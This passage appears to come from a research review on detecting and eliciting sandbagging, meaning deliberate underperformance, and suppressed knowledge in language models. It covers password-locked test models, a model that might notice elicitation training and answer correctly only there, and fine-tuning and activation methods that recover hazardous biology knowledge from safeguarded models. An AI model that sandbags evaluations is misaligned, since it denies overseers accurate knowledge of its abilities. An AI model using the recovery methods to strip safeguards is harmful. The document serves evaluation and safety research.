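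These results contradict two earlier studies, by Benton and colleagues (2024) and Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), in which anti-refusal training restored the performance of password-locked models. According to Taylor and colleagues, the earlier researchers were trying to remove sandbagging and didn't need to avoid improving honest models, so they often used anti-refusal examples much more similar to the tests.

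If that is the explanation, the earlier successes don't help much when an evaluator has no examples. A compliant reply to a dangerous biology question also demonstrates how to answer biology questions, so it could unlock a model just as any other good demonstration could, whether or not the model had ever refused.

It is less obvious why the training failed on Cedar, which underperforms broadly and should have been easy to unlock from outside the target domain. One possible reason is that Cedar already complied with most requests. A model can agree to write a phishing email and write a mediocre one, so examples of compliance don't necessarily contradict a habit of mediocre work the way a correct solution to a hard problem does. The auditing game wasn't designed to test this, so it would be worth repeating the training with compliant replies of much higher quality.

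### Training on a different task

The blue team also fine-tuned models on a single correct solution to a problem from one test and then gave them the other tests. This worked well with Cedar. Training on a solution to one science question raised its score by 17 points on the hacking challenges, where the gap was 27 points, and by 41 points on tic-tac-toe, where it reached 100%.

Training on each task except tic-tac-toe unlocked Cedar's performance on other tasks. The opponent in the tic-tac-toe test always plays the same way, so a model can win by copying the moves in the demonstration. It can presumably learn to do this while still answering other questions badly.

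Training Oak on a reasoning problem raised its reasoning score by only 7 points and did not improve its score on the hacking challenges. The blue team had tried both reasoning and programming examples during the game, saw no improvement on hacking, and wrongly became less suspicious of Oak.

### One correct demonstration of the tested task

Training on the tested task unlocked both models. For each test, the researchers found a problem that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 consistently solved and the model being studied consistently failed. They fine-tuned the failing model for up to 64 passes on one transcript of Claude's solution.

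The table gives scores in per cent. The red team made Cedar and Oak from an honest model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The last column shows how that honest model scored after the same kind of training.

| Model and test | Before | With password | After one demonstration | Honest original after one demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, reasoning | 75 | 90 | 92 | 91 |
| Cedar, programming | 44 | 48 | 53 | 50 |
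| Cedar, hacking challenges | 31 | 58 | 59 | 63 |
| Cedar, graduate-level science | 37 | 45 | 54 | 55 |
| Cedar, tic-tac-toe | 59 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Oak, hacking challenges | 28 | 41 | 64 | 63 |

In every row, the score after training is higher than the score with the password. The password score is the wrong ceiling for Oak, and using it would give a recovery fraction of 2.8. Oak scored 41% with its password, compared with 56% for the original model before any of this training, so its preparation had apparently removed some ability that the password didn't restore. The original model also improved with a demonstration, to 63%. Measured against that score, Oak's recovery fraction is 1.03.

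Oak's 36-point rise overstates how much it was sandbagging, since the password makes a difference of only 13 points. Oak failed mostly because it wrote its instructions to the tools in the wrong format, and a transcript of Claude's work shows the right format many times. The red team noted that a test program that accepted the faulty format might have removed the gap without any training.

### Honest models improve too

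The same training also raised the scores of models that weren't deliberately underperforming. One of these, Baobab, went from 55% to 65% on the science questions. The small reference model went from 61% to 71% on reasoning, and training it on a programming example instead had the same effect. On tic-tac-toe, one honest model rose from 28% to 98% and another from 5% to 59%, probably in part because they copied the winning moves.

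Part of the increase comes from how the researchers selected the score. They tested each model at several points during training, including before it began, and kept the best result, so the reported score could not be lower than the untrained model's. A single run of 78 challenges has a standard error of about 5 points, so taking the best of several runs would show a rise of a few points even if the training did nothing.

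Cedar's improvements were large and consistent enough for the blue team to identify it as a sandbagger. Baobab's 10-point gain on science also looked suspicious, and the team continued to wrongly accuse it. The team ran out of time before training any model on the hacking challenges, so it missed Oak. By the end, it had classified two of the five models correctly, up from one before it could train them.

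Measuring what a model can do is easier than detecting whether it is sandbagging. If a model scores higher after training on one demonstration, the higher score is usually the better estimate of its ability, whether the model was sandbagging or had misunderstood the format. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training for removing sandbagging, but are much less confident about using it for detection. The training needs one good demonstration from the target domain, so it isn't domain-agnostic.

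### Why Cedar unlocked and Oak did not

The simplified picture from the discussion of unlearning also fits here. In that picture, a single multiplier weakens all of Cedar's answers. Training Cedar on a science solution raises the multiplier back up, so Cedar also gets better at hacking.

Oak has a multiplier h that applies only to hacking. It already answers science questions about as well as it can, and the loss on a science example doesn't depend on h, so

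change in science loss ÷ change in h = 0

and the training has no reason to move h. More science examples wouldn't help, except by accident.

The same reasoning explains why separate passwords made little difference in Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments. Those models had several passwords, but without any of them they gave weak answers in every subject, so training examples from any subject could counter the underperformance. The result seems to depend on whether the model is underperforming on the training problems, which an evaluator can't easily check without knowing how it would score at full capability.

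A strategic sandbagger would probably be more like Oak. The o3 test described earlier gave the model a reason to do badly on one evaluation, but not on ordinary mathematics. If the model answers ordinary problems honestly, training on them won't affect its sandbagging.

### A general habit inside the model

Some evidence from activations supports the idea that a single habit can suppress performance in several subjects. Le and colleagues compared a locked model's activations when it was answering well and when it was underperforming, and took the average difference as a direction, much as other researchers find a refusal direction. They then set the activation's component along this direction to its average value when the model was answering well, rather than removing it. Marshall and colleagues did the same for refusal, using the average for harmless prompts.

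This method, called "reference-grafting", does not change any weights. It recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap in the eleven locked models when applied at five layers chosen by an automated search.

Setting the component to zero, as refusal-direction ablation does, was much less reliable and recovered from 6% to 101%. The lock has a threshold. In the smallest Qwen model, the component was about −28 when the model was locked and 68 when it was unlocked, and performance jumped at roughly 31. Zero is on the locked side of that threshold. An evaluator who tries ablation on a sandbagging model could therefore have the right direction and still see little improvement.

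Le and colleagues then computed the direction from school science questions and used it on WMDP-Bio. In models locked on both subjects, a direction from one subject worked almost as well on the other. On average across four subjects, including cybersecurity, a direction from one subject recovered between 91% and 98% of the gap on a different subject, depending on model size. The direction apparently reflects that the model is withholding an answer, rather than the subject of the answer.

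In principle, an evaluator could use this method to unlock a model's knowledge of hazardous biology by training it only on school science. But the method needs examples of the model answering honestly, which the researchers could produce because they had the password. When they did not use the password at all, recovery fell to about 28%. The lock also covered both subjects in these experiments, so little can be inferred from them about a model like Oak.

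The direction also depended on how the model had come to sandbag. The researchers compared models that sandbagged because of a prompt, fine-tuning on a password, or reinforcement learning, and found that each method produced a direction nearly at right angles to the others. A direction from prompted sandbagging recovered about 0% of the gap in a fine-tuned model. Studying the internal changes in a model prompted to sandbag may therefore reveal little about a model that learned to sandbag in training.

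### How real sandbagging may differ

Nobody has shown that any of these methods works on a model that chose by itself to underperform. The test models may also be too easy to unlock. Greenblatt and colleagues trained most of their models to do the task especially well with the password, which may have made the strong behaviour easier to recover. On two of their four tasks, even fine-tuning on the weak model's bad answers slightly improved the score, which suggests that almost any training could weaken the password lock. *An Empirical Study of Methods for SFTing Opaque Reasoning* reports difficulty training sandbagging models that could withstand "Pirate Training", a weak method unrelated to the tested skill.

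The same caution applies to later successes. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning combined with reinforcement learning reliably restored performance in mathematics, science and programming, even when the supervisors couldn't fully check the answers. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* notes that these models, too, had learned to sandbag through narrow fine-tuning, and that the tasks were short. In a long programming or research task, a model has many more chances to fail on purpose, for example by reading the wrong data file.

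A password-locked model follows a fixed rule, but a model that sandbags for a reason may have to work out which tests matter, how badly to do and how to make the failure look natural. Taylor and colleagues note that this could make the model easier to catch if it works these things out in its written reasoning. It could also make elicitation harder, because the model might notice the training and respond to it, for instance by answering correctly on any task that looks like training. The training would then have nothing to correct, and the model could continue to underperform on the real evaluation. This risk is greatest with domain-agnostic data, since harmless exercises with known answers are easy to tell apart from a test of dangerous skills.

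A developer could also build a lock that resists training. Le and colleagues tested password-locked models with an added defence, circuit-breaking, which disrupts the model's activations when the password is missing. These models still had the ability, scoring within 4 points of full performance when given the password, but fine-tuning without it recovered at most 19% of the gap. On a similar model released by Hofstätter and colleagues, reference-grafting seemed to recover 89% on multiple-choice questions, but only 35% when the model had to write a coherent answer.

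## Telling a hidden capability from a missing one

If a model's score doesn't rise after an evaluator tries one or more of these methods, the model may lack the capability, or the method may have failed to bring it out. If the score does rise, the method may have uncovered the capability or taught it. Researchers have studied both cases using models whose training they controlled, so they could often check which explanation was right.

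### Models that never learned the biology

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each on 500 billion tokens of web pages, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and instructions. One model trained on unfiltered text. For the others, they first removed documents related to the biology in WMDP-Bio.

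The filters used a list of 6,178 specialist terms that another language model had extracted from about 15,000 papers on hazardous biology. The strong filter deleted every document that contained two or more of these terms, about 8% of the web pages and 9% of the later material. The weak filter did the same for the web pages, but in the later material it passed the suspicious documents to a trained classifier, which let about half of them through. All the models still trained on the same total amount of text.

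The table gives scores in per cent. The "robust" questions are the 868 that at least one of the other models failed to answer from the options alone. In the "separate answers" test, the researchers compute the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers without showing it the options together, and count the most probable answer as its choice.

| Model | WMDP-Bio, robust questions | WMDP-Bio, separate answers | General knowledge (MMLU) |
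|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

With separate answers, the filtered models scored about the 25% expected from guessing, and they had lost less than two points of general knowledge.

For comparison, the researchers also made models that had the knowledge but could not readily use it. They applied circuit-breaking, also called representation rerouting, to the unfiltered model. This method trains small adapters that turn the activations for hazardous text at right angles to their original direction and leave those for ordinary text mostly unchanged. The original weights don't change, so they must still contain the biology knowledge.

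The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered and circuit-broken models on WikiText. Circuit-breaking quickly stopped working, and the model's biology score rose. The filtered models' scores did not change. This is the best evidence that harmless fine-tuning can distinguish suppressed knowledge from absent knowledge, because the two kinds of model had the same design and training settings.

The researchers also trained the filtered models on the missing subject itself, using 305 million tokens from papers on hazardous biology over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this attack for more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards. Ten text extracts had been enough to restore most of an unlearned model's score, so the filtered models are very unlikely to have had the same knowledge in a form that was as easy to recover.

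The attack still used less than 0.1% as much text as pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run thousands more. They suggest that good training material would be harder for an attacker to get than computing time.

These results also help with an older problem in testing unlearning. Many researchers have measured how quickly a model regains what it lost, but Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object that this approach has no reliable baseline. If a score recovers after 200 steps, nobody knows whether that is fast enough to show that the knowledge was there all along. A filtered model provides a baseline. If the model under test learns from the same papers much faster than a filtered model does, it probably had the knowledge already. The two models would need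 to be similar, because a larger or better-trained model may learn any subject faster. The test also requires papers from the target domain.

### Putting the answer in the prompt

When the prompt included an abstract containing the answer, the filtered models did well on biology questions, but the circuit-broken models still did badly.

An evaluator could use this difference as a test. Suppose a model fails a set of virology questions, and the evaluator asks each one again with a passage that contains the answer. A model that only lacks the facts should now succeed. If the model still fails, but does well with equally difficult passages on harmless subjects, something is interfering with its use of virology. The test needs material from the target domain, but it involves no training, so it can't teach the model anything permanently.

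Interference doesn't prove that the model has hidden knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit-breaking to filtered models, which had little knowledge to hide, and these too failed even when given the abstract. Success isn't conclusive either, because a sandbagging model might copy an answer from a passage and still withhold what it remembers.

A model that lacks a capability may still be unsafe, because an attacker may be able to supply the missing facts. None of the models, including those that combined filtering with circuit-breaking, resisted an attack that used both fine-tuning on biology and passages containing the answers. O'Brien and colleagues note that such a model may give an attacker little extra help, because an attacker who can search for the papers could also read them.

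Their findings concern factual knowledge, which a model learns from a small part of its training text. Other teams filtered out toxic or generally harmful text, and their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can pick up a tendency such as toxicity without any precise knowledge, so removing documents doesn't reliably prevent it. The same may apply to broad skills. A developer can plausibly keep a model from learning the details of one virus, but models learn to plan a project or find an error in a procedure from text on almost every subject.

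### A model that learned the material but did not recover it

A flat score after harmless training does not by itself show that a capability is missing, because not every suppressed model behaves like the circuit-broken ones. One exception comes from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Their method, tampering attack resistance (TAR), is meant to stop people from restoring suppressed knowledge by fine-tuning.

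They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 70.5% on WMDP-Bio, so it clearly had much of the knowledge. They first trained it to replace its activations for hazardous text with random ones. Then they repeated the following steps 750 times:

1. Simulate an attacker who fine-tunes the model for up to 64 steps.
2. Measure how certain the attacked model's predictions are on hazardous text.
3. Change the original model's weights so that the same attack would leave it less certain.

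They also trained the model to keep its predictions and activations on ordinary text, so the full loss is:

loss = λ × (certainty on hazardous text after an attack) + (prediction loss on ordinary text + change in activations on ordinary text)

Certainty here means negative entropy, which is lowest when the model assigns the same probability to every possible next token. λ is the weight given to resistance to attack relative to ordinary performance, and the researchers set it to 4 for biology.

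The finished model scored 28.1% on WMDP-Bio. To check that people could still adapt it for harmless purposes, Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned it on economics texts. Its score on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, but its WMDP-Bio score rose only to 30.1%, a recovery fraction of about 0.05. An evaluator who didn't know the model's history could easily have concluded that it had never learned the biology.

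The economics training used a learning rate one tenth of the one O'Brien and colleagues used for WikiText, so a stronger run might have recovered more. But the model did learn from it, so the biology score didn't stay flat simply because the training had no effect. Attacks on the biology safeguard itself also mostly failed. Across 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, the average WMDP-Bio score was 35.2%, compared with 64.9% for a model that had undergone RMU.

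### Whether TAR hides knowledge or destroys it

The flat score after harmless fine-tuning correctly indicated a missing capability if TAR destroys the knowledge, but was a false negative if TAR hides it. The available evidence doesn't settle which TAR does, though some of it suggests hiding.

TAR damages models. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions unrelated to the safeguard fell from 67.3% to 54.7%. Che and colleagues tested TAR independently and found that the model scored 0.12 out of 1 for written answers, compared with 0.78 for the original Llama. They call its resistance to fine-tuning "unremarkable" because a model that can barely write is of little use to an attacker or anyone else.

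But a model can lose its fluency and still keep most of its knowledge of biology. Che and colleagues also tested gradient difference, a simpler unlearning method that makes hazardous text less probable while training on ordinary text. The resulting model wrote about as badly, scoring 0.13, but their best tampering method raised its WMDP-Bio score from 25% to 67%, close to the original 70%.

An earlier version of TAR gives more direct evidence that a capability was hidden. Tamirisa and colleagues broke it by fine-tuning the model on the harmless text it was supposed to handle normally and then on biosecurity text. After 500 steps, the model scored 58.7%. The biosecurity text came from the target domain, so it could have taught the model something. But filtered models resisted far longer training on similar text, although Llama had read far more than those models, which might have helped it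 learn faster. Even so, recovery within 500 steps suggests that much of the knowledge had survived.

Tamirisa and colleagues then added this attack to the ones they simulated during training. The new version scored 29.7% after the same attack. The extra training may have destroyed the remaining knowledge, but it may just as well have blocked one way of reaching it. TAR's loss rewards uncertainty after an attack and doesn't directly measure whether the facts are still in the weights.

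The model's behaviour under attack also looks different from that of a model that lacks the knowledge. In one run of 1,000 steps on biology text, its prediction loss never fell below 7, so it gave the correct next token a probability of less than 1 in 1,000 on geometric average. A model that had never read about viruses would do much better on a virology paper, because it could still predict common words and grammar. TAR seems to disrupt everything the model does with such text.

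Some attacks still worked on the final version. Training small sets of added weights, such as adapters, had mixed success, and beyond 500 steps the outcome depended on the order of the training examples. Similarly, Deeb and Roger tried many learning rates and training lengths against RepNoise, another method designed to resist fine-tuning, and recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. An evaluator who tries one setting and sees no improvement may have chosen the wrong setting.

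Damage to a model's general abilities is a useful warning that a capability may be hidden rather than missing. Filtering barely affected the models' other knowledge, whereas TAR lowered the Llama model's score by more than 12 points. If a model does badly on the dangerous test, doesn't respond to fine-tuning on harmless data and also struggles with ordinary writing, the evaluator should treat the result as inconclusive. Better methods may eventually resist fine-tuning without this damage, and evaluators would then lose this warning sign.

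Selective sandbagging can also produce a flat score, as it did when Oak trained on reasoning problems and got no better at hacking challenges.

### When a model only gets better at the test

A higher score on WMDP-Bio is harder to interpret because models can answer at least some of the questions without the relevant knowledge. Choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and the options contain other clues. Three language models scored between 50% and 55% when O'Brien and colleagues showed them the options without the questions. All three answered the same 405 questions correctly, almost a third of the test.

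The strongly filtered model scored 39.9% on the full test, partly through skill at choosing between options. It scored 49.1% on the 405 questions that other models could guess and 34.7% on the rest. Correcting only for random guessing would therefore overstate its knowledge, implying that it knew the answers to about a fifth of the questions.

Fine-tuning can improve this skill. O'Brien and colleagues trained two of their models on almost 99,000 documents of multiple-choice questions, after removing any that matched their list of biology terms. On the robust questions, the unfiltered model's score rose from 43.6% to 45.6%, and the weakly filtered model's from 33.9% to 35.8%.

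The filtered and unfiltered models both gained about two points. For the filtered model, that would count as a recovery fraction of 0.20, although it had no suppressed knowledge to recover. The unfiltered model had nothing suppressed either, so a gain of this size isn't evidence of recovery. An evaluator who sees a small rise should check whether a comparable model with nothing suppressed also improves.

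Even more strangely, training the filtered models on false biology often raised their biology scores. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers on hazardous biology so that they were wrong. In one version the errors would not be obvious to a non-expert, and in the other Claude changed the text radically and filled it with school-level cell biology. The researchers had hoped that training on these documents would give models false beliefs and make them harder to retrain.

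False documents shouldn't teach correct answers, so the researchers suspect that training on text that reads like biology made the models better at using clues in the answer options. Some true statements may also have survived the rewriting. A higher WMDP-Bio score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has recovered, or even learned, the relevant facts.

Changing a model's activations can also raise its score without uncovering any knowledge, even when no text from the domain is added. O'Brien and colleagues searched for a fixed change to the filtered models' activations that would make them answer 32 biology questions correctly. The change also worked surprisingly well on other multiple-choice questions, but it didn't work when the models had to judge each answer separately.

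If a score rises after training, the separate-answer format is therefore a good second test. If training brought out real knowledge, the score should normally rise in both formats. If it rises only when the options appear together, the model has probably improved at multiple choice. The separate-answer format is harder, and even the unfiltered model scored only 36.3% on it, so a small real gain could be hard to distinguish from noise. The researchers also had to leave out 197 questions that didn't suit the format, such as those with "both A and C" as an option.

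### When training teaches the subject

Tests that require written answers keep the model from guessing between options, but training can still make it better at the task itself. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (January 2026) found a clear example in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* when they compared three versions of a model on 20 harmless chemistry tasks, using a scale from 0 to 8.

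| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Refusal direction removed | 0.81 |
| Unmodified | 0.87 |
| Refusal direction removed, then fine-tuned on ordinary chemistry | 1.41 |

The tasks were harmless, so refusals should not have lowered the unmodified model's score, and its 0.87 is a reasonable estimate of the full score. Removing the refusal direction lowered the score by 0.06 points, and fine-tuning then raised it by 0.60. The training did much more than reverse that loss, so the recovery fraction would be 10, which makes no sense as a share of a gap.

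Some of the increase could still be elicitation. The unmodified model might have been able to write better answers than it normally did, and good examples could have shown it what kind of answer to give. Kaunismaa and colleagues tested whether the examples worked mainly by changing the style of the answers. They trained models on answers of similar length and format about other subjects, then tested them on hazardous chemistry tasks. Training on the closest harmless subject closed 34% of the gap to a stronger model, and training on biology closed 17%.

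If style were the whole explanation, the subject would have mattered much less. When the researchers trained models on answers the models had written themselves, the gains were small at best and there were sometimes losses, which again suggests that the better results came from information in the training material.

These results support putting neighbouring science in the debatable category. Training on ordinary chemistry before a chemistry test can raise the score beyond what the model was previously capable of. The 17% from biology suggests that even a different science may teach the model something relevant, or may make it generally better at writing technical answers.

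Training a model on its own answers would be a useful control for an evaluator. These answers can't contain facts the model didn't have, so a large rise in its score would be strong evidence that the training elicited an existing capability. But the answers may contain the mistakes or evasions the evaluator wants to remove, so an unchanged score would be only weak evidence that the capability is missing.

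### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger designed a more direct way to separate recovery from teaching. They use facts such as the founding dates of international organisations, where knowing some doesn't help anyone work out the rest.

One way to test whether unlearning removed facts from a model or only hid them is to unlearn a set of facts, fine-tune the model on some of them, and measure its accuracy on the rest. The fine-tuning can't have taught the model the remaining facts, so if accuracy on them rises well above guessing, they were still in the weights.

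The researchers mainly used Llama 3 8B and four sets of facts:

- the years of major events in the twentieth century
- general-knowledge questions from MMLU, divided into broad categories with little overlap
- WMDP questions, after removing those that tested skills or relied on the same information as others
- randomly generated birth years for invented people

Each run used 628 facts for training and 157 for testing. The researchers carried out the unlearning on plain statements of the facts and the retraining on multiple-choice questions, so the model was also practising the test format. To allow for this, they gave the original model the same retraining and compared the two:

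recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after retraining ÷ original model's accuracy after retraining

For facts that Llama had learned in pretraining, most of the information was still in the model after unlearning. The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods tested, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%.

Their recovery rate differs from the recovery fraction used so far because it doesn't subtract the score before retraining. If the original model scored 70% and the unlearned one 30%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a final score of about 62%, or a recovery fraction of 0.79. With the same original score, a model that only guessed would have a recovery rate of 36%.

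To check the method, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen any of the invented birthdays, trained it on the training group and tested it on the rest. Their best accuracy was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. With only 157 test questions, the highest of several results could easily be that high by chance. The model therefore learned little or nothing about the test group from the training group.

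They also tried a harder case, in which a model had to hide some birthdays and still give others correctly. To make sure the hidden facts stayed in the model, they trained only the first half of its layers on the birthdays, to 98% accuracy. They then froze those layers and trained the second half to suppress some of the birthdays. Accuracy fell to 35% on the hidden birthdays but was still 82% on the others. When they retrained the model on some of the hidden birthdays, accuracy on the rest quickly rose to 83%.

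The method needs questions and answers from the suppressed material, so an evaluator with no virology examples can't use it in its usual form. The MMLU version comes closer to what this evaluator needs. Deeb and Roger trained on four categories of subjects and tested on a fifth that shared little information with them, and the model still recovered knowledge of the fifth. If a developer had applied the same unlearning to virology and chemistry, an evaluator could in principle retrain the model on independent chemistry facts and then test its virology. As with sandbagging, this should work only if the same suppression covers both subjects.

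A flat score is less informative than a rising one. Deeb and Roger point out that if a model hid each fact in a separate place, such as a different layer, retraining on some facts might not release the others. The method also doesn't work for skills such as programming, which are hard to divide into independent pieces because practice on one problem helps with the next.

Facts that a model learned by fine-tuning may be easier to remove than those it learned in pretraining. On the invented birthdays, the recovery rate was again high for RMU, but below 35% for the other two unlearning methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easier to reverse. Unlearning may therefore remove fine-tuned facts rather than hide them, so a model taught this way is a poor stand-in for one that learned dangerous biology in pretraining.

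### How much a result should change one's mind

A flat score is stronger evidence that a capability is missing if the method reveals hidden capabilities more often. In an invented example, an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a low-scoring model has a hidden capability. The method raises the score in 80% of models that have one and in 5% of models that don't. A rise in a model without a hidden capability is a false alarm, because it looks like recovery.

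Out of 1,000 such models, 300 would have the capability, and the method would miss 60 of them. Of the 700 without it, 665 would show no rise. The chance that a model with a flat score still has a hidden capability is

60 ÷ (60 + 665) ≈ 8%

So the result has lowered the probability from 30% to 8%, which is a substantial change. Now suppose the evaluator is worried about selective sandbagging, and the method detects it only 10% of the time. It would miss 270 of the 300 models, and the chance becomes

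270 ÷ (270 + 665) ≈ 29%

The evaluator has learned almost nothing, and running more tests of the same kind wouldn't help much. Even if three such methods were independent and all gave flat scores, the probability of a hidden capability would fall only to about 27%. In practice, the methods would probably fail for the same reason, so the drop would be smaller.

An evaluator usually doesn't know which kind of suppression to expect. Suppose the 30% consists of a 20% chance of shallow suppression, which the method detects 80% of the time, and a 10% chance of selective sandbagging, which it detects 10% of the time. After a flat score, the total chance of a hidden capability falls to about 16%. The chance of shallow suppression falls from 20% to 5%, but the chance of selective sandbagging rises from 10% to 11%. Selective sandbagging is now more than twice as likely as shallow suppression, so the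 next test should be one that can detect it.

A rise also has to be interpreted with care. If 300 of 1,000 models have the hidden capability, a test with an 80% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would show a rise in 240 models with the capability and 35 without it. The probability that a model showing a rise had the hidden capability would be 87%. If the training material is close to the target domain and often teaches the model something, the false-alarm rate might be 30%, which would lower that probability to 53%. With a 10% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, it would be 46%.

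The developer's account of the training can also help to set the starting probability of a hidden capability. That probability is lower if the developer filtered the subject out of the pretraining text, and higher if it used unlearning, because researchers have often recovered such knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they had removed or how they had checked the result. Such general statements shouldn't change the estimate much.

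### Control models

Evaluators can estimate a method's detection and false-alarm rates by trying it on models where they already know whether the capability is hidden or missing. O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered, unfiltered and circuit-broken models, and Che and colleagues have released 64 unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The TAR model is also public, and researchers can make password-locked models themselves.

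| Control model | Is the capability there? | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Yes, and the model shows it | Any rise comes from practice with the test or new learning |
| Filtered | No, or very little | A rise is a false alarm |
| Filtered, then trained on false biology | No, or very little | A rise suggests that the test rewards clues in the options |
| Unfiltered with circuit-breaking | Yes, but suppressed | The score should rise |
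| Filtered with circuit-breaking | No, or very little | The score should rise no further than the filtered model's |
| Unlearned by various methods | Mostly yes, but suppressed | The score should rise for most methods |
| TAR | Uncertain | A clear rise shows that the method can overcome some resistance to training |
| Password-locked on every subject | Yes, but suppressed | The score should rise |
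| Password-locked on the target subject only | Yes, but suppressed | A rise shows that the method can detect selective sandbagging |

The most informative comparison is between the filtered model and the unfiltered model with circuit-breaking. They have the same size and design and both score low on biology, but only the unfiltered model has the knowledge. A method that raises both scores equally doesn't distinguish hidden knowledge from missing knowledge. Testing the model that is password-locked only on the target subject is just as important, because a method can pass every other check and still fail on the kind of suppression that a strategic model might use.

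A handful of controls gives only a rough estimate of a method's detection rate. If a method works on five suppressed models out of five, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the rate is above about 55%. Showing that it is above 80% would take 14 successes out of 14. The 64 unlearned models count as far fewer than 64 independent tests because they come from only eight training runs.

The released filtered models are also small and fairly weak. They have had no formal training as chat assistants, so they aren't suitable for testing methods that remove refusals. The unfiltered model scores only about eight points higher than the strongly filtered one on the robust questions, which leaves little room to distinguish a good method from a mediocre one. Training these models used a computing contract worth $476,000, and a matched pair at the scale of today's leading models would cost far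 more. Until a developer builds such a pair, evaluators have to assume that detection rates measured on small models carry over to much larger ones.

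## What to add, and how to report the result

Suppose a model's virology score stays low after anti-refusal training, ablation and training on ordinary text, and control models show that these methods miss selective sandbagging. The evaluator can then change how the model runs in other ways, reward it for correct answers, or train it on virology itself. Each option needs more virology material than the one before. Evaluators should start with the option that needs the least, because training on more virology material is more likely to teach the model something new.

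### Methods that need no demonstrations

Prefilling takes almost no effort or compute. The evaluator writes the first few words of the model's reply, such as a phrase promising the correct answer, and the model continues from there.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, compared prefilling with a new method that switches off some of a model's attention heads. An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier words in a text to later ones, and a large model has a thousand or more. The researchers looked for heads that work closely together when a model answers honestly, but less closely when it sandbags:

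1. Ask the model the same 400 general-knowledge questions under two prompts, one telling it to answer correctly and one giving it a reason to fail. Record each head's output at the last word of the prompt.
2. Measure how closely each pair of heads varies together across the questions, and link the quarter of pairs with the strongest relationship.
3. Sort the heads into communities whose members are closely related in the honest run.
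4. Count each head's links to its own community in both runs, and select the heads that lose the most when the model sandbags.
5. Set the selected heads' outputs to zero at the last word of the prompt, and test the model again.

A head's output is a list of numbers, so step 2 gives several correlations for each pair, all between 0 and 1. The researchers combine them as follows:

strength of link = −½ × sum of log(1 − correlation²)

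A single correlation of 0.9 gives a strength of 0.83, and one of 0.3 gives only 0.05, so strong correlations count for far more than weak ones.

In all four models tested, heads had fewer links within their communities when the model sandbagged. The drop was only 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points of all possible links, but rewording the honest prompt never changed the figure by more than 0.24 points.

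The table gives scores in per cent on WMDP for two models whose prompts gave them a reason to fail.

| Treatment | Mistral-24B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 30.3 |
| Random heads off | 22.2 | 28.1 |
| Prefilling | 28.3 | 60.8 |
| Selected heads off | 45.5 | 61.3 |
| Selected heads off, with prefilling | 33.8 | 62.0 |
| Selected heads retrained on four demonstrations | 60.7 | 63.6 |

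Switching off random heads didn't help, so the choice of heads matters. Across the four models, the method lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points. On Mistral, combining it with prefilling worked worse than switching off the heads alone, so an evaluator should try each method separately before combining them.

The researchers used MMLU questions to select the heads, yet the change also raised WMDP scores. An evaluator could therefore remove the virology questions from MMLU and still use the method. However, the prompts gave the models a reason to fail on every subject, so the result doesn't show that the method would work on a model that fails only at virology. The size of the gain is also uncertain. On MMLU, Mistral gained 29 points in one test, but only 12 to 18 points when the researchers used all 13,228 test questions.

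The method helped much less with models trained to sandbag. The researchers tested two password-locked models and two that also had circuit-breaking. Without the password, they had no honest run for comparison, so they used a prefilled run instead. Prefilling alone brought these models to between 25% and 61%, and also switching off heads added about half a percentage point at most. If prefilling has no effect on a model, the evaluator has no honest run to compare with and can't select heads this way.

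The last row of the table comes from a version that does need demonstrations, although they can be about harmless subjects. It starts with the selected heads switched off, then learns a small adjustment to each one from four correct MMLU answers. If z is a head's original output, the new output is

z′ = g × z + u × (v·z)

Here g is a number and u and v are lists of numbers, all specific to that head. Both g and u start at zero, so z′ does too.

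Training so few numbers gives steadier results than fine-tuning the whole model. Over five runs on Qwen, the WMDP score had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, compared with 14.5 for full fine-tuning on the same number of demonstrations. On the two password-locked models, the adjusted heads brought the score to about 52%, while full fine-tuning reached only 28% and 18%. But prefilling alone, the simplest method, did about as well, with 57% and 50%. Niyigaba and colleagues don't claim that the lost links cause sandbagging.

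### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning can bring out a capability without demonstrations if the evaluator can score the model's answers. Greenblatt and colleagues tried this on their password-locked models, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

In expert iteration, one of the two main methods, the locked model attempts 640 problems without the password. The researchers fine-tune it on the best 64 answers, breaking ties at random. The improved model then attempts another 640 problems, and so on for 50 rounds. In iterated DPO, the other main method, the researchers have the model write two answers to each of 1,100 problems and train it to prefer the better one, skipping pairs with equal scores.

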